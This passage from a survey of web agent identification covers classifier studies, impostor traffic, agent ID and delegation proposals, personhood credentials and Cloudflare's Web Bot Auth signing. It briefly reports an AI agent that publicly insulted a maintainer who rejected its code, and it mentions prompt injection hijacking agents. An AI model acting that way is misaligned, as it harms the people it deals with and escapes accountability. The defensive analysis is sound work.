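Passing the test doesn't make a visitor trustworthy. Xu and Li acknowledge that an attacker can also use a language model, either throughout the visit or only to pass the test before a script takes over. The method can make large-scale abuse more expensive if the site repeats the test often enough, but more frequent tests also slow honest agents down and raise their costs.

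Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a challenge. Twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent did three shopping tasks in a total of 720 visits. Unlike the Munich researchers, they used real bots and gave them the same tasks as the people and the agents. Some of the bots posed as people and others as agents. Xu and Li trained four classifiers on two of the tasks and tested them on the third, repeating this until they had tested on each task once.

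Average accuracy was 95.8%, and all the errors were confusions between bots and agents. One classifier mistook 47 of the 360 bot visits for agents, another mistook 46, and a third mistook seven of the 216 agent visits for bots. A random forest made no errors.

No classifier mistook a person for software, but the test included only 24 human visits, all from four people. A detector that wrongly flagged one person in ten could easily have passed such a test. The classifiers were tested on the same bot and agent programs they had trained on, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on a new agent.

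Bots and agents that used the same tools had identical handshake codes, and several of these codes also matched those of an ordinary Chrome browser. The codes could show which tool was in use but not whether a language model was choosing the actions. This is a practical example of the problem Canale and Soulis described with their behavioural twins. The median gap between requests was longer for agents (3.2 seconds) than for people (0.6) or bots (0.4), but Xu and Li consider timing unreliable because programmers can easily change it.

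### Impostors and unannounced agents

On real websites, software may give a false identity. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes several cases from Cequence, which sells bot protection and so has an interest in showing that other defences fail.

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software that used the name of a popular AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced an error. Attackers were trying out stolen usernames and passwords, and a site that admitted visitors based on the name they gave would have let them in. The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents combined that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

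In another case, a single actor posed as 32 AI bots to look for login credentials, according to Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation*. The actor impersonated OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, among others, and also searched for private keys and cloud configuration files (Ahmed, 2026, *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*).

Genuine agents can also hide what they are. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new traffic appeared on a telecom company's sites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software signed in to customers' accounts, completed the extra security checks, read bills and put phones and other devices in shopping carts. It presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser throughout.

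The traffic stood out after a browser update. The company's customers took about two weeks to switch to the new version, but this traffic went from almost none to around 98% within 48 hours, probably because one operator was updating a large number of cloud browsers at once. A single visit with the new version would have looked normal, so Cequence needed a group of visits to see the pattern, just as Cresci's team had needed groups of accounts to find the Rome bots. The update and the launch date both point to the new agent, but neither proves who was running it.

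The telecom company let the traffic continue and monitored it, because the visits were automated but did not appear harmful. Most agent visits seem fairly harmless. In a sample of 281,627 visits from mid-October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven involved actions such as booking, buying or signing in, where an impostor can do far more damage.

Few agents offer a site any proof of identity. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, but Arkose Labs, another seller of bot protection, found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Arkose must have used other evidence to classify these sessions as legitimate, so the percentage depends on how well its detection works.

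Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do and saving extra checks for payments and account changes. At one consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, about 82% of which had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence itself classified the attempts as unauthorised, so the figure doesn't show how many customers were blocked by mistake.

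## 2024–2025: proposals for agent IDs and delegated authority

Detecting an agent does not necessarily reveal who is responsible for it. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun that offered new code to matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post that called him weak, defensive and insecure. The post referred to its writer as an AI agent, but the person who had set the agent up was hard to find and never had to take responsibility.

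Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed that websites ask visitors for proof instead of guessing what they are from their traits. Sites have to collect new fingerprints whenever an operator updates its agent, but they can check a digital signature the same way whichever model the agent uses. The proposals differ in what the visitor has to prove: which agent it is, what its user has allowed it to do, or only that a real person is behind it.

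### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent ID might work. It builds on *Visibility into AI Agents*, an earlier paper that considered identifiers alongside monitoring and activity logs. The ID combines a unique string of characters with *attributes*, meaning any information that could help someone decide how to deal with the agent.

The ID belongs to an *instance*, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. Suppose three people use the same agent software. One buys shoes, another tests stolen card numbers, and the third person's agent starts to obey instructions hidden in a web page, an attack known as *prompt injection*. A shop that could identify only the software would have to block all three or none. Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance history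 of one particular Boeing 747.

Existing identifiers are too broad or too narrow for tracking a single agent across services. A user account covers everything that one person's agents do. An API token, a code that gives a program access to a service, usually works for that service only, so two shops that had trouble with the same agent would not know it was the same one.

The operator would issue the IDs, since it can see when a user starts a new session. A saved session would keep its ID when the user reopens it, because its earlier behaviour is still relevant. If an agent creates other agents for parts of a task, each would get its own ID, linked to its parent's. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested that an ID include these links, the system's documentation, and a record of past incidents. They thought it should include the user's identity only where the stakes were high, and that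 sometimes only the authorities should be able to see that identity.

A shop that receives an ID has to guard against three kinds of fraud:

- *Tampering* means altering an ID on its way to the shop. Ordinary encrypted web connections already prevent this.
- *ID spoofing* means inventing an ID and claiming that a known operator issued it. To prevent this, the operator signs its IDs with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with a matching public key.
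- *Instance spoofing* means attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, the operator has to bind the ID cryptographically to what that particular instance sends.

These checks can establish where an ID came from, but not whether its contents are true. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the documentation it published with the first version. An ID with a valid signature could have linked to that outdated documentation.

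Chan and colleagues hoped that IDs would spread as HTTPS did. Websites adopted this encrypted connection without a central authority forcing them to, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. Sites could similarly encourage the use of IDs by letting agents that have them skip CAPTCHAs and by capping how many requests other agents can make. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, and wanted agents without IDs to keep some access.

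### From a bad order to a responsible person

Chan and colleagues illustrate the use of IDs with an investigation into scam phone calls. The same method could work if an agent ordered 30 phones from an online shop with a stolen card and the card's owner complained a week later.

1. The shop looks up the order and finds the ID that the agent presented. It identifies the operator and the instance, and links to a parent instance at a second operator.
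2. The shop reports the ID to the first operator, which can shut the instance down, and to the police.
3. The police get a warrant for the first operator's logs, which confirm that the parent instance gave the order.
4. The second operator's logs show which account started the parent.
5. The account's sign-up and payment details lead to a person.

The police might find the same person without IDs by tracing the delivery address or asking internet providers about network addresses. Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time in their example.

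The trail can also break if the shop accepted the order without an ID, the operators deleted their logs, or the user opened the account under a false name. To deal with false names, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes *identity binding*, in which somebody verifies a legal identity and links it to the agent. The shop would not need to see the name, because a trusted intermediary could keep it and release it when necessary, much as a vehicle registry can connect a licence plate to a driver.

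Even a complete trail leads only to the person who started the agent, and that person may not be to blame. A web page might have hijacked the agent, in which case investigators would need to find whoever wrote the page. Somebody might also have stolen the ID. Chan and colleagues warned against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an innocent user may not have the expertise to show what went wrong.

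### Proof of what the user allowed

If the card is genuine but the customer insists that she asked for three phones, the agent's ID can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't record what she authorised. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way to record this.

They start from two protocols that websites already use. With OAuth 2.0, a person can let one service use their data on another, for example by allowing an online calendar to read their bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is, through a provider such as Google. In the new scheme, the user signs in to the provider, registers the agent there, and gives it authority for a task. The shop then receives three *tokens*, which are pieces of data it can verify:

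| Token | Contents | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the user | That the provider has authenticated the user |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier and, if needed, the agent's abilities and limits | Which agent it is dealing with |
| Delegation token | What the agent may do, for how long, and references to the other two tokens | That this user gave this agent permission for this action |

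The new part is the delegation token, which the user signs. It can include a *hash* of each of the other tokens, a short code calculated from that token's contents. If a thief attached the delegation token to a different agent, the hashes would not match.

Such a token would help a restaurant when a customer's agent books for forty people instead of four. If the customer had authorised one table for at most six, the restaurant's software could reject the booking at once. It would still accept a mistaken booking for six, because six is within the limit. The customer could withdraw the token at any time and, if the restaurant kept a log, check what the agent had done.

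Without such tokens, an agent often uses its user's login. In *Position* (2025), a later version of the paper, South and colleagues criticise Operator, an early web agent from OpenAI, for storing logins as cookies in its browser. They considered this insecure, and it left users less able to restrict the agent, withdraw its access or review its actions.

Setting the limits is difficult because people give agents instructions in ordinary language. The meaning of a phrase such as "private emails" can vary with context, and an attacker may manipulate a language model into interpreting it too broadly. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the instruction into fixed rules, such as a list of folders the agent may open, and that the user approve them. Conventional software then enforces the rules, so even a hijacked agent can't open anything else. But the translation may contain errors,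 and users asked for approval too often tend to agree without reading the requests. If the rules apply to a shop's own systems, the user also depends on the shop to enforce them.

South and colleagues report that developers soon built prototypes of the proposal, although most handled only authentication and simple permissions. The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) announced a longer study of the same problems. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such systems would work at scale, and *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered a delegation from start to finish.

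### Proof that a person exists

Some sites need to stop one person from posing as many, but don't need to know who each visitor is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential in *Personhood credentials* that lets people prove they are real without giving their names. An issuer gives each person at most one, and neither the issuer nor the sites that accept it can trace where else the person uses it.

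A tax office, for example, could offer each person with a tax number one credential to keep on her phone. When she joins a forum, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows she has a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum identifies her by a pseudonym that works only there. If it bans her, she can't use the same credential to come back under another name. A dating site would receive a different pseudonym, so the two sites couldn't use the credential to discover that they share a member, even if they compared records with the tax office.

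Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. If a forum accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, a person could open up to five accounts. Someone who wanted a thousand accounts would need the credentials of at least 200 people. Moltbook could have used such a system to count the people behind its agents.

The scheme assumes that software can't pass for a person offline and can't forge the cryptography. The second assumption applies only to particular algorithms, and the system's operators must replace any algorithm found to have a serious weakness.

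A person can also use the credential to vouch for an agent. A marketplace would then know that a real person was behind the agent and could suspend that person if the agent cheated. It wouldn't know who the person was, so a cheated buyer would have nobody to sue. Adler and colleagues accept that some transactions need a fuller system that identifies the user.

Like a CAPTCHA, the credential also doesn't stop people from passing the check and then handing their accounts to agents. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and tells an agent to run a romance scam with it. They expect businesses to sell verified accounts if sites don't limit how many each credential can open.

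Issuers can make credentials harder to lend by having them expire or asking holders to verify themselves again, and a limit on accounts reduces the damage because a scammer has one profile instead of hundreds. But a dating site that wants only people to write the messages still needs a detector. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that are active at all hours, the kind of evidence early Twitter bot detectors used.

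### Would dishonest people enrol?

Criminals have little reason to register their agents, but Adler and colleagues argue that a missing credential would become a warning sign because honest users would want to show theirs. The strength of that sign would depend on how many honest users showed credentials.

A missing ID is nearly useless as evidence that an agent is malicious until most honest agents have one. Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits from agents, of which 100 are malicious and have no ID. If 95% of the honest visits come with an ID, 595 visits lack one, and about 17% of those are malicious. If only 2.3% of the honest visits come with one, the rate that Arkose Labs found, about 9,770 visits lack an ID, and about 1% of those are malicious, almost exactly the share among all visits.

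A malicious agent can also pretend not to be an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that a site that also serves ordinary programs can't easily require IDs, because those programs don't have any. The paper suggests tests like CAPTCHAs as a stopgap, but these work only while agents behave differently from people and other software. Unless a site demands proof from every visitor, it needs a detector to find the agents that should have shown an ID.

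### Surveillance

An ID that an agent presents everywhere could work like a tracking cookie. Sites that compared their records could learn what the agent's user reads, buys and worries about, and criminals could pick out agents with access to money. In South and colleagues' scheme, the OpenID provider can follow an agent from one service to the next. A government could force operators to reveal who is behind an agent, which might deter whistleblowers and dissidents.

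Engineers can reduce these risks. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that gives an agent a separate identifier for each party it deals with. A registry can connect these identifiers to the responsible person, and a neutral third party can hold the sensitive records until a legal process requires their release. South and colleagues also discuss *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that a user can present directly, without involving a central provider each time. A user can disclose only one fact, such as being over 18.

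No design can make every agent traceable and keep every user permanently anonymous. A court can find the person behind an agent only if somebody has a record of who it is, and a thief or an abusive government might also obtain that record. Personhood credentials leave no such record, so a shop can't use one to find a customer who ordered 30 phones on a stolen card. Traceability seems easier to justify for large purchases than for political discussion.

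### Gatekeepers

An ID issuer can turn people away, and a large website can decide whose IDs to accept. If shops recognised only a few big operators, people who run agents on their own computers would have to switch to one of those operators or lose access. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) fear that companies which already dominate search, communication and commerce will use agents to watch people more closely and make it harder for them to leave. They want open standards and agents that users control.

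The companies involved may also have conflicting interests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, which led the development of World, a system that scans people's irises and issues proof that each person is unique. *Personhood credentials* had three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses the connection with World and doesn't endorse any system.

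Adler and colleagues call for independent issuers, audits and public oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who run their own agents could use something like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites need for HTTPS. Competition between issuers would help, but each additional issuer of personhood credentials that a site accepts lets one person open another account, so sites have a reason to accept only a few.

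### People without credentials

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Other ways of proving personhood exclude different groups. DiResta notes that manual work can wear down fingerprints, and that failures in India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations. Systems that rely on other users to vouch for a newcomer are hard on people who are isolated or have just arrived.

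If there are several kinds of issuer, someone who can't use one might be able to use another. Adler and colleagues also argue that personhood credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions. They think exclusion is less likely if sites require a credential only for extra features and leave the basic service open to everyone. However, bots could then use the basic service too, and others may dismiss what people without a credential write as fake.

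### An ID is not a character reference

A valid ID can show who is responsible for an agent without showing that the agent is safe or honest. A web page can still hijack an agent that has a valid ID. A certificate of good behaviour may not help much if the certifier is careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

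Supporters of IDs can reply that a record of past incidents is better evidence than a seal, and that an ID makes it easier to stop an agent after something goes wrong. The prospect of being found may also deter some users from misusing agents. But a new instance has no record of its own, so a site still needs to watch what identified agents do.

### Stricter proof for riskier actions

Many of these drawbacks depend on how often sites ask for an ID. Hadfield and colleagues, whose proposals drew on a workshop of 25 specialists in August 2026, argue that the requirements should rise with the stakes. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Similarly, a site could ignore an agent's identity for a trivial request, check only that the agent is listed in a registry for a more important one, and ask who the user is and what they have authorised before a large transfer.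 In 2024, Chan and colleagues had also singled out large financial transactions, along with services through which agents contact people.

A shop that asked for proof only when an agent tried to sign in or pay would not have to check most agents, if its visitors resembled those in Cequence's sample. The approach is less useful against someone who copies an entire site, because each page view is harmless by itself. A user could also divide a large transfer among several agents to keep each part below the size that triggers a check. Links between parent and child IDs could expose this, but only if the site asked for IDs on small transfers too. Hadfield and colleagues add that any system must handle agents that people can copy, split and merge, and that may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

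### Two ways to turn away an honest visitor

A detector can mistake a person for a bot, and an ID rule can turn away an honest visitor who has no ID. The visitor without an ID at least knows what is missing and can try to get one, while a person flagged by a detector may never learn why and may be unable to change whatever caused it. But if no issuer will provide an ID, the visitor will be turned away from every site with the same rule, whereas a person flagged by one detector may be cleared by another.

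An ID rule rejects fewer honest visitors as more of them enroll. In the example of 10,000 agent visits, a site that refused every agent without an ID would stop all 100 malicious visits. It would also turn away 495 honest ones if 95% had IDs, and about 9,670 at the rate Arkose found. If the site slowed unidentified agents down, as Chan and colleagues recommend, the honest ones could still finish their tasks, but so could some of the malicious ones.

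A site that asks only agents for IDs can miss some agents and mistake some people for agents. It would ask those people for an agent ID, which they have no reason to own. The site could accept a personhood credential or offer another check instead, but some of them would be unable to pass either.

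## 2025–2026: signed requests and agent identity in use

In May 2025 Cloudflare announced Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests so that a website can tell whether they come from the same service as earlier ones. This requires much less of an agent than the ID proposals did, since the agent doesn't name its user or show what the user has allowed. The IETF's working group is now trying to turn the method into a standard. Its September 2026 draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, is on the standards track and expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it first.

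Agents already had other ways to identify themselves, but Meunier and Major found them all inadequate. Anyone can copy the name in a User-Agent header. An operator can publish the network addresses its agent uses, but dedicated addresses are expensive, and addresses rented from a cloud company may have several layers of ownership. An agent could also share a password with each site, but this is impractical for an agent that may visit any site on the web.

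### How a site checks a signed request

The operator keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the matching public key, which checks them.

Suppose that a shopping agent asks a shop for the page about a pair of shoes. Its request carries three extra headers:

| Header | Contents in this example | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address agent.example | Where to find the agent's public keys |
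| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts (the shop's domain name and the Signature-Agent address), the time of signing, an expiry time about three hours later, a code for the key, and the tag "web-bot-auth" | What to check, and with which key |
| Signature | A long string of characters | Whether the holder of the private key signed those parts |

The shop then checks the signature in four steps.

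1. It reads the address in Signature-Agent. If it has no keys on file for that address, it fetches them from a standard location there.
2. It picks the key that matches the code in Signature-Input. The code is a hash of the key itself.
3. It reassembles the signed parts from the request it received and checks the signature against them. The check fails if somebody has changed any of those parts or signed them with a different key.
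4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

The shop saves the keys so it doesn't have to fetch them for every request. A company that sits between the shop and its visitors, such as Cloudflare, can also do the checks for the shop.

The shop has to store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise a scraper could publish its own key at scraper.example, send one properly signed request, and wait for the shop to save the key. It could then send a request that names agent.example but is signed with that same key. A shop that looked up keys only by their codes would find the key, accept the signature and attribute the visit to agent.example. The real operator could do nothing about it, because the shop would never look at the operator's keys.

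### Copied signatures and stolen keys

The agent in the example signed only the shop's domain name and the address of its own keys, the minimum that the draft allows. Anyone who copied the three headers could attach them to a different request to the same shop until they expired, which is called a *replay*. A signature made for viewing shoes could accompany an attempt to sign in. It would not work at another shop, because the signature covers the domain name. Web connections are normally encrypted, so the copier would need access to a server that handles the request, or to that server's logs.

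Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and that agents sign more of the request, such as the page's path and whether the request reads or submits something. The signature still doesn't cover the request's body, which usually holds the contents of a form, unless the agent also adds and signs a hash of the body. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Without the hash, an intermediary could change a restaurant booking from four people to forty and the signature would still be valid.

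A site can also request that the agent sign a *nonce*, a value that the site accepts only once. This stops replays, but the site has to store every nonce it has received until the signature expires.

Operators should change their keys from time to time, publishing the new key beside the old one and removing the old one later. The shop recognises an agent by its address, not its key, so the shop's records and rules for that agent stay in place during the change.

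A stolen key is harder to deal with. The operator can remove the matching public key from its address, but each site keeps accepting signatures made with the stolen key until its saved copy of the public key expires, which takes a day in Meunier and Major's sample. The protocol gives the operator no way to warn sites before then.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody who holds a key published at agent.example signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster who registers a domain under a false name can publish keys there and produce valid signatures.

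Companies that promote signing have sometimes overstated what it proves. Browserbase, which provides browsers for other companies' agents, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents" in a cryptographically secure way. The signature can show only that a request came through Browserbase. Browserbase could also vet its customers and risk its own reputation on them, but a site would then be trusting Browserbase's vetting for evidence of good intentions.

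An agent can also abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is not meant to prevent this, since Meunier and Major designed it for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". If a shop blocks a scraper at one address, the scraper can return under a new one and still sign its requests correctly.

The protocol also doesn't cover delegation. A request can carry more than one signature. In the draft's example, an agent belonging to a user called Alice fetches a page through a remote browser. The agent signs the request, and the browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. This shows the site that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it or whether Alice agreed to any of this. Showing that would require something like the delegation tokens that South and colleagues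 proposed.

Meunier and Major also say that a site learns nothing about the sender from a request with no signature. Ordinary browsers don't sign requests, so even if every honest agent did, an unsigned request could easily come from a person.

### Signed agents and the company that lists them

A shop that receives a validly signed request from an unfamiliar address still has to decide whether to allow it. Cloudflare offers to vet agents for sites, and in late August 2025 it introduced a category called *signed agents*. *The age of agents*, by Cloudflare's Jin-Hee Lee, gives three conditions for inclusion. The agent must generally take directions from end users rather than a single company, its platform must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot belongs in the older category of *verified bots* because it collects pages for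 OpenAI itself.

Operators apply through a form, and Cloudflare publishes the accepted agents in a directory, along with the traffic it sees from each. The first outside members were ChatGPT Agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Cloudflare also listed its own Browser Rendering service.

Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Browser Rendering supply browsers for other developers' agents, so a signature from one of them identifies the platform and not the product built on it. A developer who relies on the platform's signature shares a reputation with the platform's other customers. Developers can avoid this by signing separately. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which checks web links, runs on Browser Rendering but has its own signature, and it qualifies as a verified bot although Browser Rendering does not.

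Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls signing "the right primitive" but objects to Cloudflare's control over who benefits from it. To get on Cloudflare's list, agents have to meet the company's policy and a minimum volume of traffic. Cloudflare removes agents when their traffic drops off and restores them when it picks up. A new agent with few users therefore starts at a disadvantage, however well it behaves. Agent Community also complains that the system Cloudflare adapted was designed for crawlers and has no standard place to record an agent's purpose or its user's consent.

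Cloudflare says that anyone can implement the standards it builds on, and in *Building an open Agentic Internet* it describes itself as "one option, not the whole stack". This is a fair description of the protocol, since any agent can sign requests without permission and any site can fetch the keys and check the signatures itself. But the complaint was about recognition. A small shop is unlikely to investigate every address that signs a request, and if it uses Cloudflare's list, it accepts Cloudflare's judgement. If thousands of shops do the same, an operator that Cloudflare turns down could have trouble at all of them.

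Cloudflare also sells protection to websites and sells browsers to agent developers, and it now gives site owners tools to charge agents for access. In August 2026 Cloudflare (2026) announced a wallet that would give agents a way to pay and a verifiable identity. The company has a financial interest in how many agents need its recognition, though none of this shows that it treats applicants unfairly.

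Cloudflare holds a similar position in card payments. Its *Securing agentic commerce* describes how merchants can use signed requests to recognise shopping agents under schemes from Visa and Mastercard. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* reports that the signature carries one tag while the agent is browsing and another when it pays, and that merchants can rely on Cloudflare to validate the signature. Because the agent signs the tag too, a thief can't use a copied browsing signature to pay. The card networks can also link a purchase to a cardholder, which Web Bot Auth can't do alone.

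### Agent cards and registries

In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a common format for lists of agents. Two of them work at Cloudflare and the third at Amazon. If many organisations published such lists, no single company would decide which agents sites recognise.

An operator would publish a *Signature Agent Card*, a short file that describes its agent. The card can include:

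- a name, a contact address and the location of the agent's public keys
- the User-Agent names that the agent uses
- whether a user's request sets the agent off or it scans sites by itself
- what the operator does with the content it collects
- how many requests a site should expect
- which instructions in robots.txt the agent follows

A *registry* is a list of the addresses of such cards. Anyone could publish a registry on an ordinary file server, and a site could choose which registries to use or keep its own.

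Operators write their own cards, and almost every entry is optional. A site could check some of the claims against its records, for example by counting requests or seeing whether the agent avoids pages that robots.txt excludes, but it couldn't check what the operator does with the content afterwards. The format makes it easier to have several gatekeepers, but somebody would still have to decide which agents belong in a registry.

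The proposal is an early individual draft that the working group has not adopted. Its intended status is "Informational", so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it in its current form. The June 2026 version, which expires on 28 December, still lacks the format for controlling an agent's request rate and most of the privacy section.

In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) tries to stop agents from throwing away a bad reputation by starting again, a problem that cards leave open. Drake would tie an agent's identity to a physical security component, such as a smart card or the chip that protects the keys in many computers. The manufacturer gives each component a unique key that nobody can copy out of it, so someone who wanted a thousand identities at the highest level of trust would have to buy a thousand devices. Competing registrars would issue the identities,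 much as they sell domain names, and each identity would be permanent, with its reputation attached.

Whether this would deter anyone depends on how much a new identity is worth to them. Chao Yang and colleagues had likewise compared the cost of evading detection with the profit it protected, for spammers who bought followers. A smart card is expensive for someone posting junk comments but cheap for someone selling stolen accounts. Drake also admits agents without such hardware, at a lower level of trust, because many legitimate ones run on cloud services that lack it. Dishonest agents could enter at that level too, so a site would gain protection only by giving every agent at that level less access.

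A permanent identity also makes an agent, and perhaps its user, easier to track. Meunier and Major, by contrast, advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers and against any key that belongs to one particular person. Drake's draft is also an individual one, with the intended status "Experimental". The May 2026 version expired on 24 November.

### Acting on one user of a shared agent

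If operators follow Meunier and Major's advice, a signature identifies a service that may have millions of users. A shop would then have to accept or block all of them, which is the choice Chan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Cloudflare concedes that blocking an agent platform also blocks honest users "who just want to order pizza".

Cloudflare returned to this problem on 5 November 2026 in the position paper *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, which deals mainly with personal agents that run on an operator's servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Its central rule, the *Intermediation Principle*, is that putting an agent between a user and a site should not change their business relationship or relieve anyone of responsibility for security. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, in practice, a site should be able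 to recognise users, serve them and hold them accountable as if they had visited it themselves. The agent and its operator should also be accountable, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

When a visitor used an intermediary such as a VPN, which hides the visitor's network address, a site could simply block the service and ask the visitor to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once agents make up most of the traffic. The argument depends on a forecast, and Rijo notes that the paper gives neither the current share of agent traffic nor a date when it might overtake human browsing. But a shop might find blocking too expensive long before then, if even a tenth of its customers ordered through agents.

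The paper defines a four-level scale of user identity and announces a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, meant to take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members, so outsiders can't tell whether agent operators or groups that represent users have joined.

Cloudflare's customers can act on a single user without waiting for a standard. They can use the *Hashed User ID*, which Cloudflare creates by hashing an account's username separately for each domain. Suppose that four shoppers reach a shop through the same agent, and one of them, whose ID begins with 7f3a, tries 200 stolen cards. The shop can block that ID without blocking the other three shoppers. The same username produces a different ID at another shop, so the two shops can't use the IDs to tell that they share a shopper.

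Unlike the instance IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed, the Hashed User ID needs no cooperation from the agent's operator. But it does need a username, so it can't distinguish between visitors who only read pages or pay as guests. A blocked customer can also open another account. The ID doesn't show whether the customer or the agent was responsible for the 200 attempts.

### Whose problem does identification solve?

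Cloudflare's list of 14 problems reflects the position of the site owners who buy its services. Rijo reports that, by Cloudflare's account, nearly all of them harm websites. Some are forms of fraud, such as the misuse of passwords. Others involve lost income, for example when an agent reads an article and nobody sees the advertisements. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) describes controls that now let customers block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements. A site has every right to protect its income, but identifying agents for that purpose may require different information from identifying them to prevent fraud.

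Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes this point more generally after attending the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, where engineers discussed how loosely existing protocols distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If an agent creates a second agent to do part of a task, a site might want to identify the software, the running copy, the parent agent or the user. Flanagan doubts that the site usually needs all of these. Knowing which software sent a request does little to help a site decide whether to allow it, and a site can check that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it.

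She gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a set amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might show that the traveller had looked at several airlines, but the agent's instructions could also show why. No single company needs all of this information to sell her a ticket, but companies that could link all of the agent's requests might be able to piece it together.

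Anonymous tokens would reveal less about a visitor. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* described Private Access Control Tokens, a protocol that Shopify helped develop. A site that knows a visitor well issues a token, and the visitor's browser can later present it as evidence that the visitor is a person or an authorised bot, without naming the visitor. The companies plan to submit the protocol for standardisation. As with personhood credentials, a site that relies on such a token may have no one to hold responsible if an order goes wrong.

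### How many agents identify themselves?

Every major AI platform now has a browser driven by an agent, according to *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a paper for the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. Far more products could therefore sign their requests than the four outside ones on Cloudflare's original list.

The available figures for signing differ widely, but they are shares of different things and could both be roughly right. Arkose Labs found a verified identity in only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026. TinyFish repeats a report that verified agents accounted for about 84% of "identified AI browser traffic" in June, though that figure is hard to trace and shouldn't carry much weight. The great majority of agents don't announce themselves, but those that do may well sign. If both percentages applied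 to the same traffic, only about 2.7% of sessions would count as identified.

Operators have mixed incentives to sign their agents' requests. A signature can get an agent past defences that would otherwise stop it, which is why Browserbase wanted one. But signed agents are also the easiest for a site to block if it doesn't want agents. An operator whose agent already gets through by looking like an ordinary browser has little to gain from signing until sites start to treat unsigned agents worse.

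### Which errors of bot detection does signing prevent?

Signing is most effective against impersonation. The impostor that used a popular agent's name to try out stolen passwords could not have produced that agent's signature. But a site can use this to detect impostors only if it knows that the real agent signs all its requests. An agent card would help by linking the agent's User-Agent names to its keys, so that a site could reject any visitor using one of those names without a valid signature. An impostor could still register a similar-looking address and sign from there.

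Signing also prevents some mistakes about honest agents, because two agents that look identical to a detector can have different signatures. The site doesn't have to infer which service it is dealing with, so it doesn't need to choose a threshold or keep training data up to date.

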